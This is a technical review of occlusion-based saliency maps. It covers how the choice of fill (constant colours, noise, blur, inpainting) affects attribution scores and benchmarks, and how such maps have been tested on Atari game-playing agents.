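| Mean colour | Detail and contrast | Areas close to the mean | Edges, usually weaker than those of black |
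| Random values | Shapes and detail | Nothing from the hidden pixels | A noisy texture, different in every draw |
| Blur | Small objects and fine detail | Large shapes and average brightness | A soft smear |
| Inpainting | What the surroundings do not predict | What they do predict | Content invented by the inpainting method |
| Sample from another input | What is specific to this input | What both inputs share at that place | Foreign objects and mismatched edges |

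**Black, grey and mean colour.** Using a constant colour takes little compute and gives the same map every time. However, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing pixels with the mean or any other fixed value does not necessarily remove information. For example, as the linear formula shows, an object that is already the fill's colour remains in place.

A fill described as "zero" is ambiguous. Many programs subtract the mean colour from a picture before passing it to the network. Pixels set to zero before this step are black, while pixels set to zero after it are the mean colour. Comparing two published maps therefore requires knowing which fill was used for each.

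**Random values.** In 2014, Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with random pixels because, as Grün and colleagues explain, convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a single-coloured square may affect the output unpredictably. In a linear model, random values bring no benefit. Brightness drawn evenly between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so in the white ball example it gives the same average scores as grey, −4 and −8. But the score from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 1.15, and averaging nine draws only reduces this to about 0.38. Any advantage of random values therefore comes from the network's nonlinear response to edges, and averaging out the noise takes extra runs.

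The range of the random values also matters. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate the fraction of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out per beat. They filled the patches with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the same image rather than with black, because a black area within the ultrasound image is itself a signal. This roughly keeps the mix of light and dark but destroys the structure.

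A blur avoids sharp edges, but it hides a region only if the important detail is finer than the blur. It turns a ball of a few pixels into a faint smear but leaves the middle of a large, evenly coloured wall unchanged. It also roughly preserves total brightness, so if the patch contained the whole smear, a model that adds up brightness would hardly react to the blurred ball. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* uses a blur on game screens. Trędowicz and colleagues mainly use a grey fill to score their masks on pictures, because it shows clearly what is left when only the selected pixels are kept.

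**Inpainting** fills the occluded region with content that fits its surroundings. Methods range from interpolating between neighbouring pixels to using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that conventional masks and blurs produce unrealistic images, which makes them less useful where plausibility matters, and that generative inpainting keeps the altered image close to natural ones.

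The mathematical ideal is the conditional expectation, which averages the model's output over the values the removed features could plausibly take given the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey describe how Prediction Difference Analysis, a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, removes features this way. The method requires a second model to estimate which values are plausible.

However, a plausible fill can hide the classifier's dependence on the covered pixels. Suppose two pixels have the same brightness in every picture and the classifier uses only the left one. A perfect inpainter restores the left pixel from the right one, so covering the left pixel gives a score of 0. Likewise, if the occluder covers a car's wheel, an inpainter may repaint the wheel from the rest of the car. The score is then low even if the classifier relies on wheels, because the inpainter could predict the wheel.

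The inpainter can also introduce its own biases. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes to see how vision-language models' descriptions changed. It warns that a generative model fills the gap according to what it has learned and may also alter the picture outside the mask.

**Samples from other inputs.** A patch from another photograph has natural pixels, but they may not fit the rest of the picture. In an Atari game, for example, a patch from another frame may add a second ball. Averaging over many samples makes the result depend less on any one of them, but requires one model run per sample at each position.

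The outline of the covered area can also reveal what was covered. A grey region in the shape of a dog still shows that a dog was there, whereas a square on a fixed grid has the same outline whatever it covers.

### How far the fill changes the results

Most of the evidence on fills comes from tests of finished maps, not from comparisons of occlusion maps made with different fills. The usual test is pixel flipping, which replaces pixels in the order the map ranks them and tracks the model's output. If the map is faithful, the output falls quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are replaced first. Pixel flipping also needs a fill, so its results, like the map itself, can depend on which fill is used.

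Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran pixel flipping on 100 ImageNet pictures under 40 conditions, combining five fills, four sizes of image segment and two versions of ResNet-50. The fills were the mean colour, a random training picture, a colour sampled from the picture itself, interpolation and a diffusion model. Removing the highest-ranked segments first produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods, and removing the lowest-ranked first produced 23.

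Some of these rankings may differ only by a swap between neighbours, so the counts may somewhat overstate the disagreement. But the fill also changed which method ranked first. In an example that compared three methods by removing the highest-ranked segments first, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, ranked first when the fill was a training picture and last when it came from the diffusion model.

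Blücher and colleagues compared fills by removing random segments and averaging the probability of the original class over all stages of removal. This score typically varied by 0.188 with the choice of fill, 0.074 with the number of segments, 0.055 with the network and 0.037 with the shape of the segments. Filling with a diffusion model kept the probability highest. Filling with training pictures made it fall steeply, even though their content was natural.

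Blücher and colleagues read a high score as a sign of a reliable fill, although a fill that put the original pixels back would score highest while removing nothing. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a clean removal from a failed one. They offer one piece of evidence that the diffusion model does more than restore the object. A vision transformer, which processes an image as square pieces called tokens, can omit the covered pieces altogether, and its outputs with those pieces omitted were close to its outputs with the diffusion fill. This makes the diffusion fill more credible for that network, but the fill may still sometimes repaint the missing evidence.

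The best fill also depended on the network and the patch size, so a fill that worked for one network is only a starting point for another. One of the two ResNet-50 networks had been trained with more elaborate image alterations than the other, and it stayed confident when large parts of a picture were covered with the mean colour. Simple fills worked better with large patches, and inpainting worked better with small ones because it had less missing content to generate.

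A map has an advantage when the test uses the same fill that was used to make the map, as Lei You noted of KernelSHAP. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with four fills and tested each version with all four. When the test used interpolation, the Shapley values calculated with interpolation scored 0.47 and those calculated with the mean colour scored 0.40.

*AIM* examines the artefacts more directly. In this work, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) compared zeros, interpolation with a little noise, and adversarial values. They obtained the adversarial values by changing the image in ten steps chosen to increase the classifier's error, strongly enough that replacing every pixel brought accuracy down to about chance. For images, they used three data sets and three convolutional networks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels went first, as a fraction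 of the loss when all pixels were replaced:

| Ranking | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Plain gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |

When pixels were replaced with zeros, a random ranking did as much damage as Grad-CAM, and the plain gradient did more than either. With the other two fills, Grad-CAM did the most damage. Scattered zeros may disrupt an image wherever they fall, and Grad-CAM produces fewer isolated pixels because it marks large connected areas. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise found that both isolated pixels and lost information contribute to the fall in output.

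Removing pixels in the opposite order provides a control. When the removed pixels were replaced with zeros, the gap between the two curves was 0.555 for Grad-CAM, 0.314 for the gradient and −0.001 for the random ranking. Grad-CAM is ahead again on this measure because the zeros do some damage in both curves, and subtracting one curve from the other cancels part of it. Blücher and colleagues use the same difference, which reduced their 17 and 23 rankings to 7.

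Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two orders of removal ranked the explanation methods alike. On ImageNet, the rank correlations for the three networks were between −0.62 and −0.31 with zeros, so methods that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.61 with adversarial values and between 0.76 and 0.82 with interpolation. Interpolation was thus the most consistent on ImageNet, but Hsieh and colleagues caution that a fill can also produce consistent rankings because it leaves predictive information in the picture.

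They conclude that adversarial values generally reduce bias, partly because the gap for a random ranking is closer to zero. Their image results offer little support, since the gap is −0.001 with zeros and 0.000 with adversarial values. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so almost any fill should pass this test on images. The advantage is clearer for recordings of brain activity over time, where the gap is 0.126 with zeros and 0.003 with adversarial values.

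Adversarial values are also a poor choice of fill for an occlusion map. They add small changes designed to mislead the network instead of removing an object. A large effect shows that the network is vulnerable to such changes in a region, but doesn't show that it normally uses that region.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) removed pixels from medical images in the order given by several maps, and the results again varied with the fill value. It also included a reference map restricted to the area that experts had marked as relevant. This map should have been among the best, but it was not consistently so. Either the fill distorted the test or the classifier used something outside the marked area, and the test results are consistent with both explanations.

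### Making the occluder familiar to the model

Another way to reduce the artefact is to keep a simple fill and train the network on pictures that contain it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, trained ImageNet networks for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with one random patch set to zero in half of the pictures. They left the other half intact so that the networks also kept training on normal pictures. The patch's position was random, so it carried no information about the class.

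They then deleted, from each test picture, the patch whose loss hurt accuracy most. From their accuracy figures one can calculate how many percentage points this cost before and after the extra training:

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.2 | 23.0 |
| VGG-16 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 41.8 | 37.6 |

For ResNet-50, the loss shrank by about a third, while accuracy on intact pictures rose by 0.8 points. This suggests that even a single patch can do considerable damage just by being unfamiliar. But the extra training may also have taught the network to rely on other parts of the object when one is missing, so the reduction doesn't measure the artefact alone.

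Hesse and colleagues use these networks to score explanation methods. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide each picture into 16 patches.
2. Delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the target class falls.
3. Add up the values of the explanation map within each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the falls and the sums, and average it over all pictures.

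The falls in step 2 are an occlusion map with 16 patches. An occlusion map made with the same patches and fill would therefore score a perfect 1, so the score can't be used to test whether occlusion is right. It measures how well other methods predict occlusion results once the network has adapted to the fill. The best general-purpose method reached only 0.25 on ResNet-50. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to distinguish well.

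The ranking of the 23 methods hardly depended on the fill. The ranking with zeros correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random values and at 0.96 with the one for a strong blur. Hesse and colleagues deleted one patch at a time from networks trained for each fill, whereas Blücher and colleagues went on deleting until nothing was left and did not train their networks for it, so their results may not conflict even though they seem to contradict each other. The order of the methods can stay the same even if the important patches change, so neither result shows that two fills produce the same map for a given picture.

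Training alone had a modest effect on the ranking, since the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.89. The main drawback of training is that the map then explains the retrained network instead of the original. Hesse and colleagues found that the target class probabilities of the original and retrained ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 for the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. That is close enough for comparing methods, but someone investigating a particular mistake by the original network still needs to check that the retrained one makes it too. Retraining ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

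Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random, which considerably reduced the number of changed answers. For vision transformers, they recommend dropping the tokens of the covered area, which requires no fill or retraining. With the tokens dropped, the predictions stayed roughly evenly distributed over the classes, and the model often kept its original answer even when large parts of the picture were missing. But the covered area has to follow the token grid, and the method can't be used with the convolutional networks common in Atari agents. Using a transformer without dropping the tokens isn't enough, because the one Sridhar and colleagues used for the brain scan still changed its answer when patches were blacked out.

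MCal, a method from Sridhar and colleagues, corrects the network's outputs without changing the network. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, and fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a covered image matches the original prediction for the intact one. Any local optimum of this fitting problem is also a global one, and the method needs only the network's outputs. It reduced missingness bias on images, text and tables of medical data.

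In an occlusion map with a fixed patch size, b adds the same amount to the target logit at every position, so it cannot change the ranking of the patches. Only W can change the ranking, by using the other logits. If a black square raises the logit for "maze" whenever it lowers the one for "dog", the correction can learn to compensate. It cannot distinguish an artefact from a real loss of evidence if both change the logits in the same way. Training also rewards the correction for restoring the original answer, even when the patch has hidden the evidence for it.

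*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) presents Occlusion+, an earlier correction to the sliding patch that adjusts occlusion for out-of-distribution inputs, and tests it with patches of 50 × 50 pixels. Occlusion+ outperformed plain occlusion mainly on Deletion+, a modified deletion score from the same paper. Participants in a user study also strongly preferred its maps, but this is evidence only that the maps are plausible to people.

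### Checks for a finished map

**Repeat the map with a second fill.** Keep the target output, patch size and stride the same, and compare the rankings of the patches. For two fills b and b′, the scores at each position differ by

M_b(P) − M_b′(P) = f(x with P filled by b′) − f(x with P filled by b).

Subtracting the scores for two fills at the same patch cancels out the output for the intact picture. If both fills are constant colours, neither altered picture contains any of the hidden pixels, so the difference comes only from changing the occluder's colour. In the white ball example, the scores for black and grey differ by 8 for every patch in the right half, whether or not it contains the ball. If such differences are as large as the scores, the map reflects the occluder's colour as much as the picture's content.

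Comparing the top-ranked patches from two fills is also useful, but their overlap should be measured against chance. Two random selections of 20 patches from 441 share about one patch on average. The second fill should have different weaknesses from the first. Black and dark grey create similar edges, and their maps may agree for that reason, so a constant colour and a blur make a better pair.

Inpainting needs the same check. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* regenerated all 1,306 of its altered scenes with a second inpainting model of a different type. The gap between people and vision-language models remained statistically significant, which makes it less likely that the first inpainter caused it.

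**Covering an empty part of the screen is a useful check.** The output should hardly change. If it does, the change shows how large a score can be with no object under the patch. Testing several empty positions is better than testing one, because the effect can vary across the picture. In the white ball example, a grey patch has no effect in the left half and an effect of −8 in the right.

As a control, Han and Kim cover an equal area elsewhere and subtract the absolute change in the network's output from the absolute change caused by covering the ventricle. Covering the ventricle changed one network's output six times as much as the control did, but another's only twice as much. Without the control, part of the change from covering the ventricle would have counted as evidence that the networks use it.

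As with overlapping patches, absolute values should come last. In the right half of the example screen, the grey patch scores −4 over the ball and −8 over empty space. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −4 − (−8) = 4, the same score as with the black fill. Taking absolute values first gives 4 − 8 = −4, which makes the ball seem less important than empty space. The signed subtraction is exact here because the weights are equal, but in a trained network it is only an approximation, since the occluder may interact with its surroundings. An area that looks empty to a person may also matter to an agent, for instance because the absence of a ball there affects its choice.

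**Repeat random fills.** Han and Kim ran two independent batches of three draws for every case and compared the results. With A and B as the averages of the two batches, they calculated the reliability as

λ = Cov(A, B)/Var((A + B)/2),

where values near 1 mean that the differences between cases are real and not due to the draw. They obtained 0.90 to 0.98. The same calculation over the patches of one map shows whether more draws are needed. It does not detect an artefact that every draw shares.

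**The occluder should cover every copy of the evidence.** A small effect may mean that the evidence is still visible elsewhere in the input. When Han and Kim covered the ventricle in only 2 of 32 video frames, the effect was 0.95 times that of the control, as if the network did not use the ventricle. Covering it in all frames doubled the effect relative to the control. If single-frame patches on an Atari stack produce a blank map, a second map is therefore needed, with each patch applied to all the frames.

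One check is to cover random patches in a few hundred inputs and compare how often the model chooses each class or action before and after. A strong shift towards one class or action suggests that the occluder itself prompts it. None of these checks establishes that a fill is neutral. Tuning the fill on inputs whose causal pixels are known is a more direct test.

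## What tests on Atari agents found

As with Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, nobody knows independently which pixels a trained Atari agent uses, so researchers have tested the maps indirectly. They have planted a useful cue in the picture, scrambled the network's weights, revealed pixels in the order a map ranks them, and altered the game to check conclusions drawn from maps.

### Blurring part of one frame

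Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a local blur to avoid the artificial edges of a constant fill. For a frame I and a position (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I × (1 − M) + A × M, calculated pixel by pixel,

where A is a copy of the frame under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a mask in the shape of a Gaussian bump, centred on (i, j) with a variance of 25, and it sets how much of each pixel comes from the blurred copy. If the mask is 1 at its centre, it is 0.61 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.14 at 10, so the altered area has no sharp border. A white ball of 2 × 2 pixels on a black screen keeps about 7 per cent of its brightness at the centre of the mask.

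The agents' action probabilities (the policy) and their estimate of the present situation (the value) each have their own map:

S_policy = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)², summed over the actions a

S_value = ½ (V − V′)²

Here zₐ is the logit of action a, V is the value, and the primes mark the outputs after blurring. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. They placed the mask at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the resulting map to full size. An 80 × 80 frame takes 256 altered runs. The coarse grid does not skip small objects because, away from the edges, every pixel is within two rows and two columns of a mask centre, where the mask is still at least 0.85.

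Squaring the differences removes their sign, as in an absolute map. The policy score also combines all actions into one number. With six actions, a blur that raises every logit by 2 gets a score of 12, even though the action probabilities don't change.

The Pong agent in this study beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map marked the agent's paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent hardly needs to track the ball because it has learned a precise series of moves that works in a deterministic game. But the method blurs only the newest frame, so a low score for the ball could also mean that the agent's memory already contains the ball's path from earlier frames.

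They studied the agents' memory separately by shrinking its contents by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, the change affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### A hint planted in the frame

In the same study, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for which one region of the frame was important by design. They encoded an expert agent's most probable action as a pattern of hint pixels at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's action from these frames. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels held random values. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

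The maps differed clearly in all three games. Maps of agents with useful hints marked the hint pixels, while the control agents' maps showed reliance on the game itself. Both kinds of agent had hint pixels in the same place, so an artefact of blurring bright pixels at the top of a frame should appear in both sets of maps. The difference between them is therefore good evidence that the maps reflect what the agents learned.

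However, the experiment tests only one region, and Greydanus and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not score them. They also did not scramble the hints after training to measure how much the agents relied on them. In some frames the maps marked both the hint and the ball, and the experiment does not show whether the ball mattered there.

They also showed 31 students videos of a Breakout agent of each kind. The maps helped the students find a flaw that was hard to see in the play of the agent that relied on hint pixels. Without maps, 35.5 per cent said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and with maps 58.1 per cent did. About two thirds of the students who saw the maps identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information.

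Huber and colleagues doubt that planted features can easily serve as a general test for reinforcement learning agents. These agents have no ready-made data set to alter, and it is unclear how an artificial feature should affect their long-term decisions. Greydanus and colleagues avoided both problems by training agents to imitate an expert, so their result may not apply to agents that learn from rewards.

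### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues compared plain occlusion with four other perturbation methods on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. For each game they trained one agent, a deep Q-network, which outputs a value for every action. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

| Method | What it hides | What it scores |
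|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A square patch, filled with one colour | The fall in one action's value |
| Noise Sensitivity | A blurred circle, after Greydanus and colleagues | The squared change in all action values |
| SARFA | A blurred or black circle | The change specific to one action |
| RISE | Random parts of the whole screen | The average action value when a pixel is visible |
| LIME | Random combinations of image segments | A segment's weight in a simple model of the outputs |

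Puri and colleagues designed SARFA in 2020 for agents that choose between actions. It turns the action values into probabilities with a softmax and measures Δp, the fall in the probability of the action under study. A second quantity, K = 1/(1 + D), measures whether the agent's preferences among the other actions stay the same. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities of those actions before and after the change, so K is 1 if nothing shifts among them. The score combines the two:

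S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

In the earlier example, an agent valued "left" at 50 and "right" at 48. If occluding a patch lowers both values by 10, the probabilities stay the same, so SARFA gives the patch a score of 0, while plain occlusion gives it 10. If occluding a patch changes the values to 49 and 51, the probability of "left" falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and the SARFA score is 0.86. SARFA therefore mainly highlights patches that affect which action the agent chooses.

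Huber and colleagues tested 4,918 combinations of settings on ten game states. To choose these states, they ranked 28 versions of occlusion on 1,000 Pac-Man states and looked for ten that gave a similar ranking. The rank correlations between the two rankings were 0.96 for the choice of action and 0.95 for the value of the state. The researchers scored each combination with the insertion metric, averaging over two fills and combining the results for the two kinds of output.

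For plain occlusion with a black fill, the tuning scores and running times per map were:

| Patch | Tuning score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 6.76 | 10.94 |
| 2 × 2 | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 4 × 4 | −0.06 | 0.69 |

The times are roughly inversely proportional to patch area, which suggests that the patches lay side by side without overlap. A single pixel was the best patch, even though covering one pixel may hardly change a network's output. The insertion metric uses only the order of the scores, so tiny differences can produce a good ranking.

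The three-second limit excluded the 1 × 1 patch, so the comparison used a black 2 × 2 patch for plain occlusion. The results therefore don't show plain occlusion at its best. The limit also affected SARFA, whose tuning score fell from 7.03 with a black circle of radius 1 to 1.46 with radius 2.

### Scrambling the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Huber and colleagues randomized the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and made a new map after each step. They compared each new map with the original on 1,000 states per game, using three measures of similarity. A map that differed from the original only in sign counted as similar.

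Most of the methods passed, including plain occlusion. Randomizing the output layer had little effect on the Noise Sensitivity maps, although this layer most directly affects the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles hardly changed this result. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

Huber and colleagues attribute the problem to the formula, which takes all actions into account and so picks up a general change in the outputs. The mathematics supports this when the output layer is linear. Suppose a blur changes the layer below by a vector d, and the output layer multiplies that vector by a matrix W. If the entries of W are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance s², the expected sum of squared changes is

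E‖Wd‖² = m s² ‖d‖²,

where m is the number of actions. The expected score depends only on the length of d, which is the same before and after the output layer becomes random. The map can therefore keep much of its pattern. The change in a single action's value depends on the direction of d as well, so new weights rearrange its map.

LIME did poorly only on the measure that compares edges. It divides a given screen into the same segments every time, so the borders between segments remain in its maps even when the scores change. The poor result therefore does not necessarily mean that LIME ignores the weights.

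Passing the test is a low bar. A map may respond to every weight in the network and still rank the pixels badly.

### Revealing 84 pixels at a time

The insertion metric tests how a map ranks pixels. Huber and colleagues started from a fully covered screen and revealed 84 pixels at each step, about 1.2 per cent of the 7,056 positions, beginning with those the map ranked highest. They recorded the agent's output after each step and used the area under the resulting curve as the score, which is high when the output rises early. They used two fills for the covered pixels, black and random values between 0 and 1.

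They also measured the action value, divided by its value for the full screen, to represent the agent's estimate of the state. They used the advantage to represent its choice of action, taking the average of all action values as the value of the state.

The metric reveals 84 pixels per step, so it cannot distinguish a precise map from a rough one if both rank all the pixels that matter in their top 84. Suppose the output depends only on a ball of 2 × 2 pixels. One map ranks these four pixels first, and another marks a 9 × 9 square and ranks the ball's pixels last among its 81. With either map, the first step reveals the whole ball, so both maps get the same score. Revealing one pixel at a time would distinguish them, but it would take 7,056 steps per state instead of 84.

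A map can also raise its score by pushing the output above its original value. The score is the average height of the curve if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as scores near 0.5 for random maps in three of the games suggest. The curve for the action value ends at 1, but occlusion scored 5.65 on Frostbite, which would mean that the agent valued the partly revealed screens, on average, at more than five times the full screen. This can happen when the pixels that raise the value are revealed before those that lower it. Occlusion can produce this order because it keeps the sign of each effect, while Noise Sensitivity cannot because it squares the effects. Dividing by the full-screen value also gives great weight to states where that value is small.

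Huber and colleagues avoided a deletion metric because it resembles how perturbation methods make their maps. Insertion shares some of this problem, because in a linear model, revealing a pixel raises the output by exactly that pixel's occlusion score for the same fill. Occluding single pixels with a matching fill therefore gives the best possible insertion order in a linear model. For the random values, grey is the fill that matches on average.

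### Where plain occlusion ranked

The table gives the mean scores over 1,000 states per game. The ranks compare seven versions of the five methods, because LIME was tested with three ways of segmenting the image. Huber and colleagues ran the grey version of occlusion afterwards, so it is not ranked.

| Game | Output | Test fill | Occlusion (black) | Rank of 7 | Best of 7 | Random map | Occlusion (grey) |
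|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Action value | Black | 3.08 | 1 | Occlusion 3.08 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Pac-Man | Action value | Random | 0.54 | 6 | RISE 1.10 | 0.85 | 2.98 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | Black | 1.23 | 2 | SARFA 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | Random | −0.52 | 6 | RISE −0.01 | −0.22 | 0.44 |
| Breakout | Action value | Black | 3.16 | 5 | LIME 7.48 | 2.13 | 1.99 |
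| Breakout | Action value | Random | −0.72 | 3 | LIME −0.48 | −2.21 | −0.83 |
| Breakout | Advantage | Black | 0.02 | 7 | LIME 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Breakout | Advantage | Random | −0.42 | 3 | RISE 0.85 | −0.76 | 0.40 |
| Frostbite | Action value | Black | 5.65 | 1 | Occlusion 5.65 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Frostbite | Action value | Random | 0.56 | 5 | RISE 0.92 | 0.88 | 3.54 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | Black | 0.59 | 2 | SARFA 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
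| Frostbite | Advantage | Random | 0.31 | 3 | Noise Sensitivity 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Space Invaders | Action value | Black | 1.01 | 4 | LIME 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Space Invaders | Action value | Random | −0.70 | 3 | RISE −0.39 | −1.10 | 0.07 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | Black | 0.28 | 3 | SARFA 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | Random | 0.76 | Joint 5 | LIME 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.04 |

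Black occlusion came first in two of the 16 rows and last in one. Counting only LIME's best version in each row would put occlusion last of five in three rows: Breakout's advantage with a black test fill, and the action values of Pac-Man and Frostbite with a random fill. Black occlusion also scored below a random map in six rows, five of which used the random fill.

The grey version shows how much these results depend on matching fills. With a random test fill, grey occlusion beat all seven original scores in six of eight rows, and the other two rows were for Breakout. With a black test fill, it beat a random map in only one row. These reversals fit the linear calculation. SARFA with a blur also did better with the random fill than with the black one in most cases, so blurring did not remove the dependence.

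For a given fill, the result also depended on the output. The table compares black occlusion with black SARFA when the test fill was black too:

| Game | Action value: occlusion | Action value: SARFA | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

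Occlusion did better on the action value in every game, and SARFA did better on the advantage. In Pac-Man, maps from the other methods frequently marked the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. The score helps to estimate how well the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose the next move. A map that marks the score may therefore correctly show what affects the agent's estimate of the state without showing what affects its choice of action.

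Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. In Pac-Man, occlusion had the best score, 3.08, with a standard deviation of 3.2 across the states. A version of LIME came second with 2.83 and a standard deviation of 5.3. Even if all 1,000 states were independent and the two sets of scores were treated as independent samples, the gap of 0.25 would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Successive game states resemble each other, so the evidence is even weaker than this suggests. Each game was also tested with only one agent, so the results cannot show how much the ranking would vary between agents trained in the same way.

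Huber and colleagues conclude that no method shows, in general, which region mattered most for a decision. Black occlusion in Pac-Man does show which visible objects affected the agent's estimate of the state, which is a narrower question. The game's background is black, so covering an object with black removes it from the image.

### Changing the game

The insertion metric measures how well a map ranks pixels, but people usually want to know what an agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that used maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers interpreted the marked regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour, but only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

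Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in a form that an experiment can refute: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter move objects or change the score directly. The game could draw the altered screens, but it usually could not draw a screen with a blurred or covered patch. For each screen, they made maps with three methods: the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, a gradient method, and object saliency, which masks whole objects.

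**Aiming at tunnels in Breakout.** Good Breakout agents often send the ball repeatedly at one part of the brick wall until it breaks through. Maps mark the gap strongly, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the marked area with it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and found that the gap was marked less strongly when it moved left and more strongly when it moved right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The strong marking therefore depended on where the tunnel was, and the claim did not hold for tunnels in general.

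In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, possibly because the agent uses the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it at intervals with random numbers, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died earlier, but the score's object saliency over time stayed close to that in the unaltered game. The correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward were only 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The score's saliency therefore did not indicate how the agent would behave.

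In Amidar, measurements over 1,000 frames did not support the researchers' impression from watching the maps that enemies seemed more salient when close to the player. Only two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation between distance and object saliency, and these were in opposite directions (0.119 and −0.275). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

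They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which must then be tested with experiments, but cannot explain an agent's behaviour on their own.

But as Huber and colleagues note, a hypothesis can fail either because the map is faulty or because people misread a correct map. The three cases fit the second explanation well. A network that learned to play with tunnels mostly in one place may respond differently to a tunnel elsewhere, and a faithful map would show that difference. In Amidar, the maps marked the score as important, and changing the score did affect how well the agent played. This supports the view that the maps correctly marked those pixels as important, but not the idea that the agent uses the score as a guide. For the enemies, the saliency values contradicted what the observers thought they had seen.

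The reply limits the criticism to the inference from pixels to concepts, but it does not show that the maps were right, since nobody knew the true causal pixels in any of the three cases. The inference is still a serious problem for anyone using a map to explain behaviour, because a map describes only one screen and "the agent aims at tunnels" is a claim about many.

### Tracking reliance on objects during training

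Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combined maps of many screens with tests of behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they measured the share of saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and followed these shares through training. They call a share "attention", although the networks have no attention mechanism. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the units of each layer, working backwards to the pixels. They used the same 50 screens per game throughout training, so any changes in the shares came from the network.

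They compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents per algorithm and game. In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score towards the ball and the paddle for all four algorithms, before their play improved noticeably. The algorithms later diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, and about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO.

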